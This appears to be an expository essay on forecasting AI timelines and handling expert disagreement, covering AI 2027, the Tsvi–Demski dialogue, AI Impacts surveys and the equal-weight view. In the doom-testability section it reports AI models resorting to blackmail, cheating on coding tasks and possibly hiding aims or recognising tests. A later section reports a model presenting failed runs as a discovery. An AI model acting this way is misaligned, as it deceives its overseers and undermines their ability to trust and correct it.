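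Lifland replied that the critique had found real mistakes, but he defended the faster curve. He argued that if AI will eventually do every task people can, however long, its task length must at some point become unlimited, which an exponential curve can't represent. He also expected later doublings to be easier, because someone who can manage a one-year project already has most of the skills for a two-year project. These are good reasons to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but weaker reasons to think it has already started to, and they don't support 10% rather than 5% or 20%.

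In December 2025, the group released a revised model. It relates task length to effective compute instead of calendar time, still allows later doublings to become easier, and models in more detail how AI might speed up AI research. Its dates for fully automated coding were some years later than the old model's. The group attributed most of the change to lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. As with biological anchors, the most disputed assumption was not the one that changed the result most when the forecasters revised their work.

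### Whether a prediction of doom can be tested

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, object that Yudkowsky and Soares's case for extinction can't be tested. They argue that a theory about how training shapes an AI's motives should predict something about the systems people already train. If it predicts only what superintelligent AI will do, nobody can find out that it is wrong until it is too late to matter.

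Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would most naturally predict AI systems plotting against people, yet millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is poor evidence of an AI's real motives, because companies train models to appear friendly. Barnett and colleagues see a pattern in this. They say Yudkowsky and Soares neither foresaw language models nor predicted that such capable systems would be so easy to make helpful, but claimed afterwards that each development fitted their theory.

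Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from existing systems. Their examples include a Claude model that resorted to blackmail, another that often cheated on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They think such behavior is what we should expect from AI whose alien drives mostly, but not entirely, coincide with being helpful. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all too human. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point response by S.K., suggests that a better candidate for an alien drive is the unexplained fascination with spirals that some models have developed.

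Yudkowsky and Soares count examples such as blackmail in favour of their theory, so they must count a failure to find such behaviour against it. The rules of probability fix the size of each change. Suppose someone gives the theory a credence of 50%, and thinks testers have an 80% chance of finding serious misbehaviour if the theory is true and a 60% chance if it is false. If the testers find it, the credence should rise to 0.40 ÷ 0.70, or 57%. If they don't, it should fall to 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or 33%.

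Defenders can accept this and still deny that good behaviour is strong evidence. S.K. points out that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model with bad aims would gain nothing by trying. Models may also recognise when someone is testing them. If so, nearly all of today's systems would behave well whether the theory was true or false. Suppose the chance of seeing no attempted takeover is 99% if the theory is true and 99.9% if it is false. Someone who initially gave the theory a 50% chance of being true should then lower that only to about 49.8%.

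A reader of the essay adds that the argument for danger rests partly on logic. If a person can already describe how an AI could benefit from deceiving its trainers, a more capable AI could presumably work it out too, even if today's models can't. This supports taking the possibility seriously, but it doesn't show how likely training is to produce an AI that wants to deceive, so it can't by itself justify great confidence.

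Another reply is that testability depends on which theories we are comparing. People who expected rapid progress towards powerful AI made predictions that could have failed, and some of those who had expected slow progress have since changed their minds. But if an optimist and a pessimist both expect increasingly capable and mostly well-behaved AI until an AI could take over, no earlier observation can show which of them is right. The optimist's claim that developers will keep fixing problems in time is then as hard to test as the pessimist's claim. Critics accept that an endpoint is sometimes easier to predict than the path, but they answer that someone who predicts an asteroid strike can usually say where the asteroid will appear in the sky on the way.

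The two sides also disagree about whether there will be anything to observe. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a time before AI can kill everyone and a time after, and hold that methods developed in the first period must work on the first try in the second. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI is like Microsoft, hard to shut down but unable to take over the world. Such systems could resist control in some circumstances, so people would learn how they behave when they have something to gain. On this view, the theory can be tested, but only later. If AI passes through the middle period very quickly, or hides its aims until it is strong enough, Yudkowsky and Soares may be right that the evidence won't come in time.

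*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks by misaligned*, a post responding to the essay, agrees that the pessimists' theory is unfalsifiable, but suspects that estimates on both sides mostly reflect what people believed at the start. Optimists begin with the record of earlier technologies, which people made safe by trial and error, and pessimists with the idea that it is obviously dangerous to build something more powerful than humanity. Each side then asks the other for proof, but an untestable theory may still be true, so neither can win by pointing out that the other has no proof. Unfalsifiability is a problem, however, for credences near 0 or 1. Someone who says that extinction is 95% likely, or 1% likely, needs more than a starting point and an argument that no result so far could have weakened.

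### Making a forecast easier to check

Forecasters can often say beforehand what would count against a premise, even if they can't test it fully. If the next doubling of task length takes six months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the fifth should take about 3.9 months. If the fifth takes six months or more, that is evidence against the predicted speed-up, and a forecaster who wrote this down beforehand can't easily explain it away. Ord and colleagues suggest something similar for catastrophes. If a theory of catastrophes also predicts smaller, more common accidents, people can compare those predictions with what happens.

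Yudkowsky and Soares could say how they expect AI to behave once it can evade control in limited settings, and what record of good behaviour would reduce their confidence. Barnett and colleagues could say which faults they expect developers to fix, and how many new versions of a model would have to show the same fault before they doubted that trial and error was working. Both groups should also say how testers would know that the AI hadn't recognised that it was being tested, because otherwise the losing side will raise that doubt afterwards.

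It also helps to change each premise and report how far the forecast moves. Cotra published tools for this, but her forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median in Alexander's 2026 account of the debate. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had complained that the model used single values instead of ranges for important quantities such as algorithmic progress. In the simplified version above, a forecaster who was sure that AI needed 10¹² times the compute of GPT-3, and gave each of the two growth rates an even chance, would have given a 50% chance to AI arriving by 2032. A forecaster who doesn't want to assign probabilities to the possible shapes of a curve can give a separate date for each. A forecast of "about three and a half years if doublings keep getting 10% shorter, and five and a half if they don't" is more informative than a single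 date between the two.

Changing a model's numbers can't reveal an option that the model leaves out, so a forecaster has to assign some probability to the whole approach being wrong. If a model gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving by a certain year, a forecaster who is 75% confident in the model, and would say 30% without it, should say 0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.30, or 13.5%. The 30% needs its own support, for instance from a different method or from people who reject the model. It also has to allow for errors in both directions, unlike the 10% that Cotra set aside.

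This allowance can also grow too large, as the catch-all categories did in Kaufman's early estimate for cryonics. One allowance for the whole model, with a stated size and direction, is easier for others to criticize. Ord and colleagues also recommend having one team make the assessment and another play devil's advocate to find mistakes.

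## How to judge a charge of inconsistency

A devil's advocate often notices that a forecaster has voiced doubts that seem to contradict the forecast. Whether they do depends on details that people skip when they argue, so a critic should check those details in order.

1. State both claims in the speaker's own terms, including the definitions, dates and probabilities.
2. Make sure that the same person held both claims at the same time.
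3. Ask whether the conclusion needs the doubtful premise or only gets support from it. If it needs the premise, it can't be the more probable of the two.
4. Ask how likely the speaker would think the conclusion if the premise were false.
5. Look for a hidden premise, an unstated assumption that the argument needs in order to reach its conclusion.
6. If the claims still clash, compare the evidence for them before deciding which one has to go.

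The fourth check has an exact form. Rearranging the total-probability rule gives

P(*C* given not-*p*) = [P(*C*) − P(*C* given *p*) × P(*p*)] ÷ P(not-*p*).

If the result is above 1, the speaker is too confident of the conclusion for the claims to fit together, and if it is below 0, they aren't confident enough. A result from 0 to 1 is consistent, though the speaker may not want to defend it. The sixth check is necessary because a clash, like that of the sceptic who steers a bicycle around trees, shows that the attitudes don't fit together but not which one is wrong.

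Many charges fail at the first check. For example, the AI company Anthropic has predicted AGI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* asks what probability the company assigns to this, because some of the company's statements, such as "we expect", suggest more than 50% and others don't. Until Anthropic answers, nobody can tell whether the prediction conflicts with any doubts the company has expressed.

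Two claims can also seem inconsistent because they define a term differently. For example, a person could agree with both Ethan Mollick and Tsvi about AGI. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do with a computer, and he judges that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. Tsvi's definition requires that an AGI be able to go on improving itself, and he puts the chance of one by 2030 at about 1%.

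### Tsvi's argument from missing ideas

Tsvi's dispute with Demski in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* is a good case to try the procedure on, because they answered each other at length and one of them changed his forecast.

Tsvi argues for long timelines in five steps:

1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas.
2. Computers don't contain those ideas by default, just as a pile of steel isn't by default a bridge. Before we look at current systems, we should therefore think that general intelligence is probably a long way off.
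3. There is no strong evidence that people already have all or most of the ideas.
4. So we should be fairly uninformed about when it will arrive, though the success of current systems should make us expect it somewhat sooner.
5. Being uninformed means spreading our expectations over a long period.

Demski accepts the first step but thinks the ideas are easier to find than Tsvi does. He objects to the second because the same reasoning seems to show that bridges are always a long way off, yet they become much more likely once people are trying to build them. A reader replied that at most times when there were no bridges, they *were* a long way off. Demski answered that this depends on what we take as given. Almost everything in the modern world looks improbable if we start from a lifeless planet, but people who have already gathered the steel beams will probably manage to build a bridge.

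Tsvi then explained that even intelligent builders can't put up a bridge until they understand loads and steel. He hadn't meant that bridges need to appear by chance. Demski compared today's AI companies to an architect who throws so many beams into the river that people can eventually drive across the heap. Tsvi said the heap would collapse under the first truck. By this point they agreed that what matters is how much the builders already know, which the third step covers.

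As evidence on that, Demski says he can talk to his computer much as he would to a person. Tsvi thinks people rightly concluded from this that machines had become surprisingly intelligent, but should also have concluded that conversation takes less intelligence than they had thought. Demski partly agrees, since he had expected such a fluent machine to understand much more.

The last step has a hidden premise. Being uninformed doesn't tell us how to spread our expectations, as the even spreads over years and over doublings showed, so Tsvi needs a reason to prefer a spread that puts little probability on the next few years. His reason is that the history of ideas suggests that important ones are very rare. He says most researchers never have one, and a lucky researcher has only one in a lifetime. But this is a claim about how research works, and Demski denies it.

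Tsvi's own forecast also has to pass the fourth check. Suppose he gave a 10% chance to the claim that today's methods already contain nearly all the necessary ideas, and thought that AGI would be 50% likely by 2030 if they did. His chance of AGI by 2030 would then be at least 5%. To stay at 1%, he can give the claim a credence of at most 2%. For that, he needs fairly strong evidence that people don't have the ideas, not just a lack of strong evidence that they do. He does offer some, pointing out that current systems do badly at novel tasks, that they learn from far more data than people do, and that a human who knew as much as they know could do a great deal more with it.

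### The charge of a hidden premise

Demski's forecast is harder to pin down than Tsvi's. At the start of the dialogue, Tsvi says Demski gives about 50% by 2029, and later he argues against 60% by 2030. Demski says his median is decades away just after he talks to Tsvi and a few years away just after he talks to Kokotajlo. They also disagree about what to call what they are forecasting. Demski wants to use "AGI" for today's fairly general systems and "ASI", for artificial superintelligence, for the dangerous kind that comes later. Tsvi objects that half of what they are arguing about is whether today's systems are generally intelligent.

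A careless critic could easily combine two claims that Demski never held at the same time. In 2016, he privately gave a 50% chance that deep learning, the method behind today's systems, was the right approach to AGI. In the dialogue, he says his real credence must have been much lower, because he was surprised when it worked. Neither estimate was his view of deep learning in 2025.

Tsvi actually accuses him of leaving out a premise. Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme. "Tweety is a bird, so Tweety can fly" is an example, since it depends on the unstated premise that Tweety isn't a penguin. As Tsvi reconstructs it, the argument for short timelines starts from the premise that AI keeps succeeding at new tasks, with the concession that it does much worse at truly novel ones. The conclusion is that the companies' current research will very soon produce systems that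 succeed at those as well.

The observations need a further assumption to support the conclusion, and Tsvi suggests several. One is that AI is getting steadily more creative and will continue to. Another is that uncreative AI will help human researchers reach creative AI within a couple of years. A third is that today's AI is already fully creative. Demski accepts versions of the first two. He thinks that current systems are slightly creative and will become more so, and that AI doesn't need much creativity to speed up research.

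Leaving out a premise isn't a contradiction, and people do it in nearly every conversation. It is a fault only if the speaker doesn't believe the premise or has too little evidence for it. Tsvi objects on the second ground, because he can't see what would justify a figure as high as 60%.

### Demski's replies

Demski first argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at about the human level, since successive models had written like a schoolchild, then an undergraduate, then a graduate student. Tsvi answered that it would be no coincidence, because the models learn from text that people wrote. Demski conceded that this defeated the argument in that form.

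Demski then argued that developers have already found ways past this limit. For ChatGPT in 2022, they added training on people's judgments about which answers are better. A model trained this way can in principle give answers as good as the best that people can recognize, which are often better than those people could write. For the reasoning models of 2024, they added problems whose answers a computer can check, and computers can check work well beyond human ability. He expects more changes of this kind.

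Mateusz, who had attended a live debate between Demski and Tsvi, compared this to whack-a-mole. People who worry about AI safety say that fixing problems one at a time is hopeless because there will always be one that no one has thought of. Mateusz thought the same applied to making AI more capable. Even if Demski has an answer to every shortcoming Tsvi names, he should still expect others that nobody has named.

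Demski replied that safety work differs from capabilities work. Once an AI is powerful enough, the first safety problem that people miss may kill them, but developers who fail to make an AI more capable can try again. This is a good answer to the claim that AGI needs a complete theory of intelligence first, but it is less useful for predicting when AGI will arrive. Mateusz later pointed out that Demski had to show more than that developers would succeed eventually, because his forecast was for 2030. By Demski's own count, changes as large as the two above have come only about once every two years.

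He argues that automating research could shorten that interval. He thinks AI research has suffered for decades from a shortage of labour to try out ideas. A professor's design for a thinking machine might take several generations of graduate students thirty years to build. If AI could write the code in a few weeks, researchers could test every neglected idea and learn quickly from the results. Even an AI with no ideas of its own could help by combining everything useful in the existing literature.

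Tsvi agrees that AI will speed up some research, but doubts that it will more than double the pace at which people approach general intelligence. He says the scarce ideas come from long struggle with a problem, and a researcher with ten times as much free time won't have ten times as many of them. He also doubts that the big companies are looking for these ideas, and working three times as fast hardly matters if they are working on the wrong thing.

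Demski also thinks AGI will arrive either quite soon or much later. Companies have been increasing the computing power of their largest training systems by about 3.55 times a year, and he doesn't believe they can afford to continue beyond about 2030. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 13% chance of arriving in each of the next five years, if it hasn't arrived already, and 3% in each year after that. The chance that it arrives is then 50% within five years, but only 63% within fifteen.

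Tsvi found this hard to believe. Current methods might need a little improvement, a fair amount, or a lot, so he would expect the yearly chance to fall gradually. Demski answered that around 2030 the money for larger systems runs out fairly suddenly, while confidence in the current approach declines gradually if it keeps falling short. Demski's forecast is coherent, because a limit on spending is a definite reason for the yearly chance to drop. How sharply it drops depends on how much of the progress comes from spending.

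### What the forecast commits Demski to

The fourth check applies here because Demski's conclusion doesn't need the premise that the current approach is sufficient. Researchers might find what is missing in time. By the earlier calculation, someone who gives that premise a 50% chance and AGI within five years a 60% chance must give AGI at least a 20% chance in that time if the approach isn't sufficient.

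That minimum assumes that a sufficient approach would certainly lead to AGI within five years, but it might take ten. The table shows, for each of the three forecasts in the dialogue, how likely AGI within five years must be if the current approach is not sufficient. The 50% probability that the current approach is sufficient is only an illustration.

| Chance of AGI in five years if the approach suffices | Forecast of 60% | Forecast of 50% | Forecast of 30% |
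|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 0% | Forecast too low |
| 80% | 40% | 20% | Forecast too low |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 40% | 80% | 60% | 20% |

Some of these combinations are consistent but make no sense. Someone might forecast a 60% chance of AGI in five years while giving a 50% chance that the approach is sufficient. If they think a sufficient approach has only a 40% chance of producing AGI in that time, they have to give an insufficient one an 80% chance. To defend the 60% forecast sensibly, they need to give a sufficient approach more than a 60% chance.

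Demski also says that if the only change by mid-2030 were larger training runs, he would give superintelligence a chance of no more than 10%, so nearly all of his forecast must come from new methods. If he is 90% sure that developers will find at least one more change as important as the last two, the remaining 10% of cases can add at most 1 percentage point to his forecast. A forecast of 60% then requires a probability of at least 0.59 ÷ 0.9, or about 66%, that the new methods will be enough. A forecast of 30% requires only about 32%.

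Demski's claims are consistent by this test. He can say that current systems lack something and still give 60% to AGI by 2030, provided he thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the next change or two in training will supply it. Tsvi's question about what justifies such a figure is fair and much more specific than asking why Demski is so confident.

Towards the end, Demski went through the next few years step by step and reached a similar point. If large changes come every two years, people will probably make only one or two more before AI starts to speed up research substantially. So either those changes must be enough to produce AI research assistants capable of major innovation, or larger systems must reach that level before the money runs out in about 2028. He wasn't sure this was plausible, and lowered his forecast to about 30%.

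He also conceded that his argument might need the premise that current AI has some creativity. He had tended to say that even if it had none, a wave of AI-assisted research would soon change that. But on some definitions of creativity, an AI with none could not produce such a wave. Tsvi was still not satisfied. He thought a forecast of 30% within five years required both that people are already close and that the companies are making the right kind of progress. He also thought that anyone predicting a first bridge within a few years should have seen its essential parts working.

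Demski resolved the tension by lowering his forecast, but the arithmetic did not require him to. He could have kept the 60% if he had found better evidence that the next change in training would be enough, or that current systems were more creative than he had granted.

### What 2026 has added about novelty

Some of the evidence that Demski and Tsvi agreed on is now out of date. When Demski asked a model to prove a new theorem, it typically produced a plausible argument with a basic logical error, and often assumed what it was supposed to prove. He suspected that developers had trained the models to please people rather than admit defeat, and that better training could fix this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model has since helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* lists two open problems in theoretical physics that Fable 5.2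 has solved.

A reader of the dialogue asked Tsvi whether AI solutions to some of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős had changed his mind. Tsvi answered that the solutions had changed it very little, and that he hadn't examined how the AI found them. He distinguishes proving something new from inventing a concept that mathematicians find interesting and use. He would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians started taking many such concepts from AI.

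Demski warned in the dialogue that people can always redefine creativity as whatever AI can't yet do. Tsvi has a defence, because he predicted in the same dialogue that language models probably wouldn't come up with many interesting mathematical concepts in the next few years, and he didn't predict that they would fail to prove theorems. But he weakened this defence by adding that even interesting concepts might not be much of a step towards general intelligence. If so, his prediction could fail without counting for much against his view.

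The proofs are still some evidence against Tsvi. Demski had expected that a model trained to prove harder and harder theorems would eventually have to invent abstractions as it worked, and he thought Tsvi expected something more like memorizing. A model is more likely to solve a long-standing problem if Demski is right, but how much more likely depends on whether the solution needed a new idea or a lot of patient work with old ones.

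Evidence from research work is less favourable to Demski. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its own staff. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. A month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at open-ended ones. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models.

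Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, come closest to testing the disputed premise. They asked AI agents to discover a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the agents had never seen. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. These are early results for a single technique, but AI would have to invent techniques to make the next big change in training by itself.

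If models mostly reuse existing ideas, that is a reason to doubt Demski's premise that they are quickly becoming more creative. It hardly weakens the other premise of his forecast, because he had said that an AI that only combined existing ideas would speed up human researchers a great deal. Tsvi had denied that such a speed-up would bring general intelligence much closer, and tests of what AI can do alone can't settle whether it would.

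### Whether the *AI 2027* authors moved their date

In late 2025 and early 2026, newspapers reported that *AI 2027* had postponed its forecast. *AI 2027* had never treated 2027 as certain, so the apparent charge of inconsistency fails at the first check.

Lifland and colleagues add in their January 2026 clarification that some reports also failed the second check. The group's forecasting website displayed results based on Lifland's estimates, and several newspapers presented them as Kokotajlo's. The clarification lists each man's median forecasts for the arrival of AGI over the years, some reconstructed from old public statements.

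| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 (early for Kokotajlo, July for Lifland) | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Comparing Kokotajlo's old forecast with Lifland's new one, or the reverse, can show almost any change. Compared with his own earlier forecast, each man's did move later after *AI 2027* came out, by about two and a half years for Kokotajlo and three and a half for Lifland, so the newspapers were right about the direction. But they held the earlier and later views at different times and gave reasons for the change. Lifland, for example, moved his median to 2033 partly because the group had corrected mistakes in its model.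 Readers can reasonably consider forecasts less reliable when they move this much, but that doesn't make the two men inconsistent.

The scenario invites another misunderstanding because it describes in detail events that its authors say nobody can predict. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that they chose what they thought most likely for the main developments, then had to fill in many details they considered unlikely. For example, he recalls thinking that the goals they gave the AIs had only about a 10% or 20% chance of being right. They could consistently doubt most of the details and still think the story was roughly the most likely course of events.

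The August 2026 forecasts are all conditional on governments not slowing AI down, and Lifland and colleagues admit that they hadn't been clear about whether the earlier forecasts were too. So if a median moved earlier between January and August, part of the shift could come from a change in the question.

### Two dates from one survey

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast for that reached 50% only in 2116.

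An occupation seems to consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation. Full automation of occupations should therefore be at least as likely by any given date as full automation of tasks. The researchers' answers appear to break this rule, because they put full automation of occupations 69 years later than full automation of tasks. The group's 2022 survey had also found a gap, with 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations.

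The second check matters here because the survey gave many of its questions to random subsets of the participants. The two dates therefore come largely from different people, and comparing them can't show that any particular researcher was inconsistent. But if every researcher would have given occupations at least as high a probability by 2047 as tasks, the average for occupations would also have been at least as high. The subsets were large and random, so they should have been much alike. Some researchers must therefore have been likely to give conflicting answers if asked both questions, unless they understood the questions in a way that removes the conflict.

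Researchers may have had reasons to answer the two questions differently. Someone could think that a nurse's or a judge's occupation involves more than a list of tasks, for instance because people want a human being in the role. The question about tasks also included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations did not. This difference probably explains only a little of the gap. If researchers thought there was a 20% chance of a disruption that would prevent automation, a 50% forecast would fall to 40% without that assumption.

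The order of the questions may have had more effect. The survey asked about several particular occupations before asking about all occupations. That may have led researchers to think of the jobs that would be hardest to automate, whereas "every task" is abstract and doesn't bring a difficult example to mind. This could be similar to how people's estimates of the risk from AI change when they split the outcome in different ways.

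Even if the wording caused the clash, we still can't tell which date is wrong. Someone who expects AI soon can say that thinking about particular jobs made the researchers too cautious, and someone who expects it late can say that the abstract question made them careless. The survey team said they didn't know what caused the gap. A person who quotes 2047 as what AI researchers believe, without mentioning 2116, has chosen between the two dates without giving a reason.

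## How to disagree about AI timelines

Two people can each have consistent beliefs about AI and still have timelines that differ by decades. The researchers in AI Impacts' survey gave very different dates for when machines will do every task, and even the middle 80% of their combined forecast runs from a few years to centuries ahead. A forecaster who finds that equally well-informed people disagree with them has to decide how much to change their own forecast. Philosophers have mostly debated this question using simpler examples.

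### Splitting the bill

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes five friends who agree to add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split it evenly. Suppose two of them, Nina and Omar, work out each share in their heads, and Nina gets $43 while Omar gets $45. They have done this many times before, and when they disagreed, they were right equally often. Neither is more tired or has drunk more wine than usual. Christensen thinks both should now consider $43 and $45 about equally likely.

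Before the meal, both would have said that if their answers differed, either person was equally likely to be wrong. Nina's calculation now seems right to her, but she knew in advance that it would. Christensen therefore holds that people should judge who has made the mistake without relying on the reasoning in dispute. Nina can't argue that Omar must be wrong because the answer is $43. But if Omar says $450, which is more than the whole bill, she can dismiss his answer, because checking a share against the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and Omar has probably not done it.

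*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) defends a general rule called the equal-weight view. Before learning that Omar disagrees, and setting aside her reasoning about this bill, Nina would have had some level of confidence that she would be right if they disagreed. Once she learns that he does disagree, she should be exactly that confident that she is right. Here that is 50%, but it might be 80% on a hot evening if she knew that Omar, unlike her, can't think straight in hot weather. The view gives equal weight only to people one thinks equally likely to be right.

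In his main argument, Elga imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. They start out thinking they are equally good judges, but one of them is 70% confident of being right whenever they disagree. After a hundred disagreements, that friend will expect to have been right about seventy times and will be almost certain of being the better judge. Elga thinks this is absurd, because comparing their answers gave neither of them any evidence about who was better.

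Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, holds a rival view: when two people with the same evidence disagree, who is being reasonable usually depends on whose conclusion the evidence better supports. If Nina did the sum correctly, she may stand by her answer. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly later defended the "Total Evidence View", which takes account of both the original evidence and the disagreement. Suppose the weather data support a 20% chance of rain, and two equally good forecasters say 20% and 80%. Splitting the difference would take both to 50%, whatever the data showed. Kelly thinks the data must still carry some weight, so the right answer is below 50%.

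The advice to give the better reading more weight seems right about what the evidence supports, but it is hard to use. The forecaster who said 80% also believes the data are on their side, so the advice will encourage both forecasters to stand firm.

Kelly also thinks two people can sometimes keep slightly different credences, because evidence rarely singles out one exact number. Christensen had already argued against allowing this, using the example of two doctors who have studied the same patient. One gives 65% to a theory that calls for an excruciating treatment, and the other gives it 35%. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to prescribe the treatment while admitting that the evidence supports the colleague's figure just as well.

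Excellent philosophers reject the equal-weight view, so by its own standard its defenders should be less confident in it. In *Disagreement*, an interview with 3:16, Christensen admits that he is probably a bit more confident in this kind of view than it allows.

### When several opinions come from one source

Suppose the share must be either $43 or $45, and each friend gets such sums right nine times out of ten. Nina says $43, and four others say $45. If they all worked alone, the odds in favour of $45 are 9 × 9 × 9 to 1, or 729 to 1. But if Omar worked out $45 and the other three read it off his phone, Nina faces only one independent opinion, and the odds are even. Elga accepts that a person should give way to a large majority of peers, but only if those peers reached their conclusions independently.

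AI forecasters often don't form their timelines independently. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander says that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project on timelines. He sides with Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's earlier ones, partly because he agrees with Lifland more in conversation and partly because he can't fully follow Kokotajlo's argument about computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo work on the same forecasting model. Someone who treats the three men's views as independent evidence will therefore count some of the same work more than once.

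Deference can also make a group look better informed than it is. Suppose three forecasters have medians of 2028, 2034 and 2046, which average 2036. If each moves halfway to the average, their medians become 2032, 2035 and 2041. The gap between the earliest and the latest shrinks from eighteen years to nine, although none of the forecasters has learned anything new about AI. A newcomer who sees only the revised dates may mistake the closer agreement for stronger evidence and defer to it in turn.

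### Ord's case for a wide forecast

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nearly everyone should respond to lasting expert disagreement with a wide distribution over when advanced AI will arrive. He puts Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at one end of the debate. Amodei said in early 2025 that AI comparable to a country full of geniuses would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Ege Erdil, whose median for fully automating remote work was 2045, is at the other end. Someone with a narrow range would have to think it very unlikely that any peer who disagrees sees things more clearly, though Ord says this happens half the time. Many of these people also bring evidence from fields that no single person can judge.

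His other reason is that the experts are unsure. Ord works out that Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later. Ord's own forecast for transformative AI is even wider.

Ord thinks it is reasonable to mix the distributions that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave in 2023. Mixing means averaging the probabilities for each year rather than the dates. Suppose one forecaster is 90% sure AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2032, and another is 90% sure it will arrive between 2044 and 2048. Averaging their central dates gives 2038, a year both consider unlikely. Averaging their probabilities gives at least 45% to each period, which represents the disagreement much better.

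Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that, across their questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. If we measure variation by variance, the average squared distance from the mean, then a mixture of the experts' forecasts has about twice the variance of a typical expert's forecast. Its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 1.4 times as large. Someone who adopts a single expert's range is therefore probably overconfident, even if that range honestly reflects the expert's uncertainty.

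People who accept Ord's argument for wide forecasts can still disagree about where to centre them. Ord gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in the next five years, while Kokotajlo gives expert-level AI a 50% chance by 2030. These milestones differ a little, but they would probably still disagree if they forecast the same one. Ord thinks part of the public argument is an illusion. One side stresses that AI could come within a few years and the other that it will more likely take ten or twenty, and both claims are true on his own distribution.

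### Better arguments and better judges

Averaging estimates can hide a good argument. If four friends say $45 and Nina says $43 because the waiter charged them for a bottle nobody ordered, the others should check the bill, because her reason gives them more evidence than her disagreement alone.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, collected forecasts from 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and experts on the subject gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Suppose someone in 2022 had a good argument for 60%. Moving halfway to the superforecasters would have left them at 31%. This shows that a large group of careful people can be badly wrong together. It can't show that lone dissenters are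 usually right, because it is a single question that stands out for its surprising result.

Some experts may also be better placed to judge AI timelines. The equal-weight view lets people give more weight to experts they have independent reason to trust. For example, people at AI companies see systems before the public does, but they also have an interest in the companies' success. It is hard to weigh these facts without relying on one's own opinion of AI.

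Elga describes a similar problem in politics. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these, so even when she sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be right about it. If she set aside her views on all these questions, Elga thinks she would lose so much of her outlook that she would have no definite opinion of Beth's judgment. Ann therefore doesn't have to treat Beth as a peer.

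Arguments about AI can be tangled in the same way. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe their position and that of *AI 2027* as worldviews, in which assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading the evidence support one another. A forecaster who is convinced that AI will soon speed up its own development may judge other people's competence by whether they expect this too. If both camps judge competence by agreement with their own views, each can dismiss the other and still follow the equal-weight view. Elga insists that the equal-weight view requires much more deference than most people show, but it can't determine how much Ann should defer to Beth.

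Ord's first reason is therefore weaker for someone who doesn't regard the people who disagree with them as peers. His claim that the evidence is too thin to settle the date would also support a wide forecast on Kelly's view. A reply to someone who thinks they have strong evidence for a narrow range would have to address that evidence rather than count the experts who disagree.

### Two recent forecasts

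Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His main reason is that AI already seems clever enough for most such work, and is quickly getting better at long tasks and understanding its situation. His forecast extends past 2045 partly because he might be wrong about everything, and partly to allow for the views of people such as Narayanan and Kapoor.

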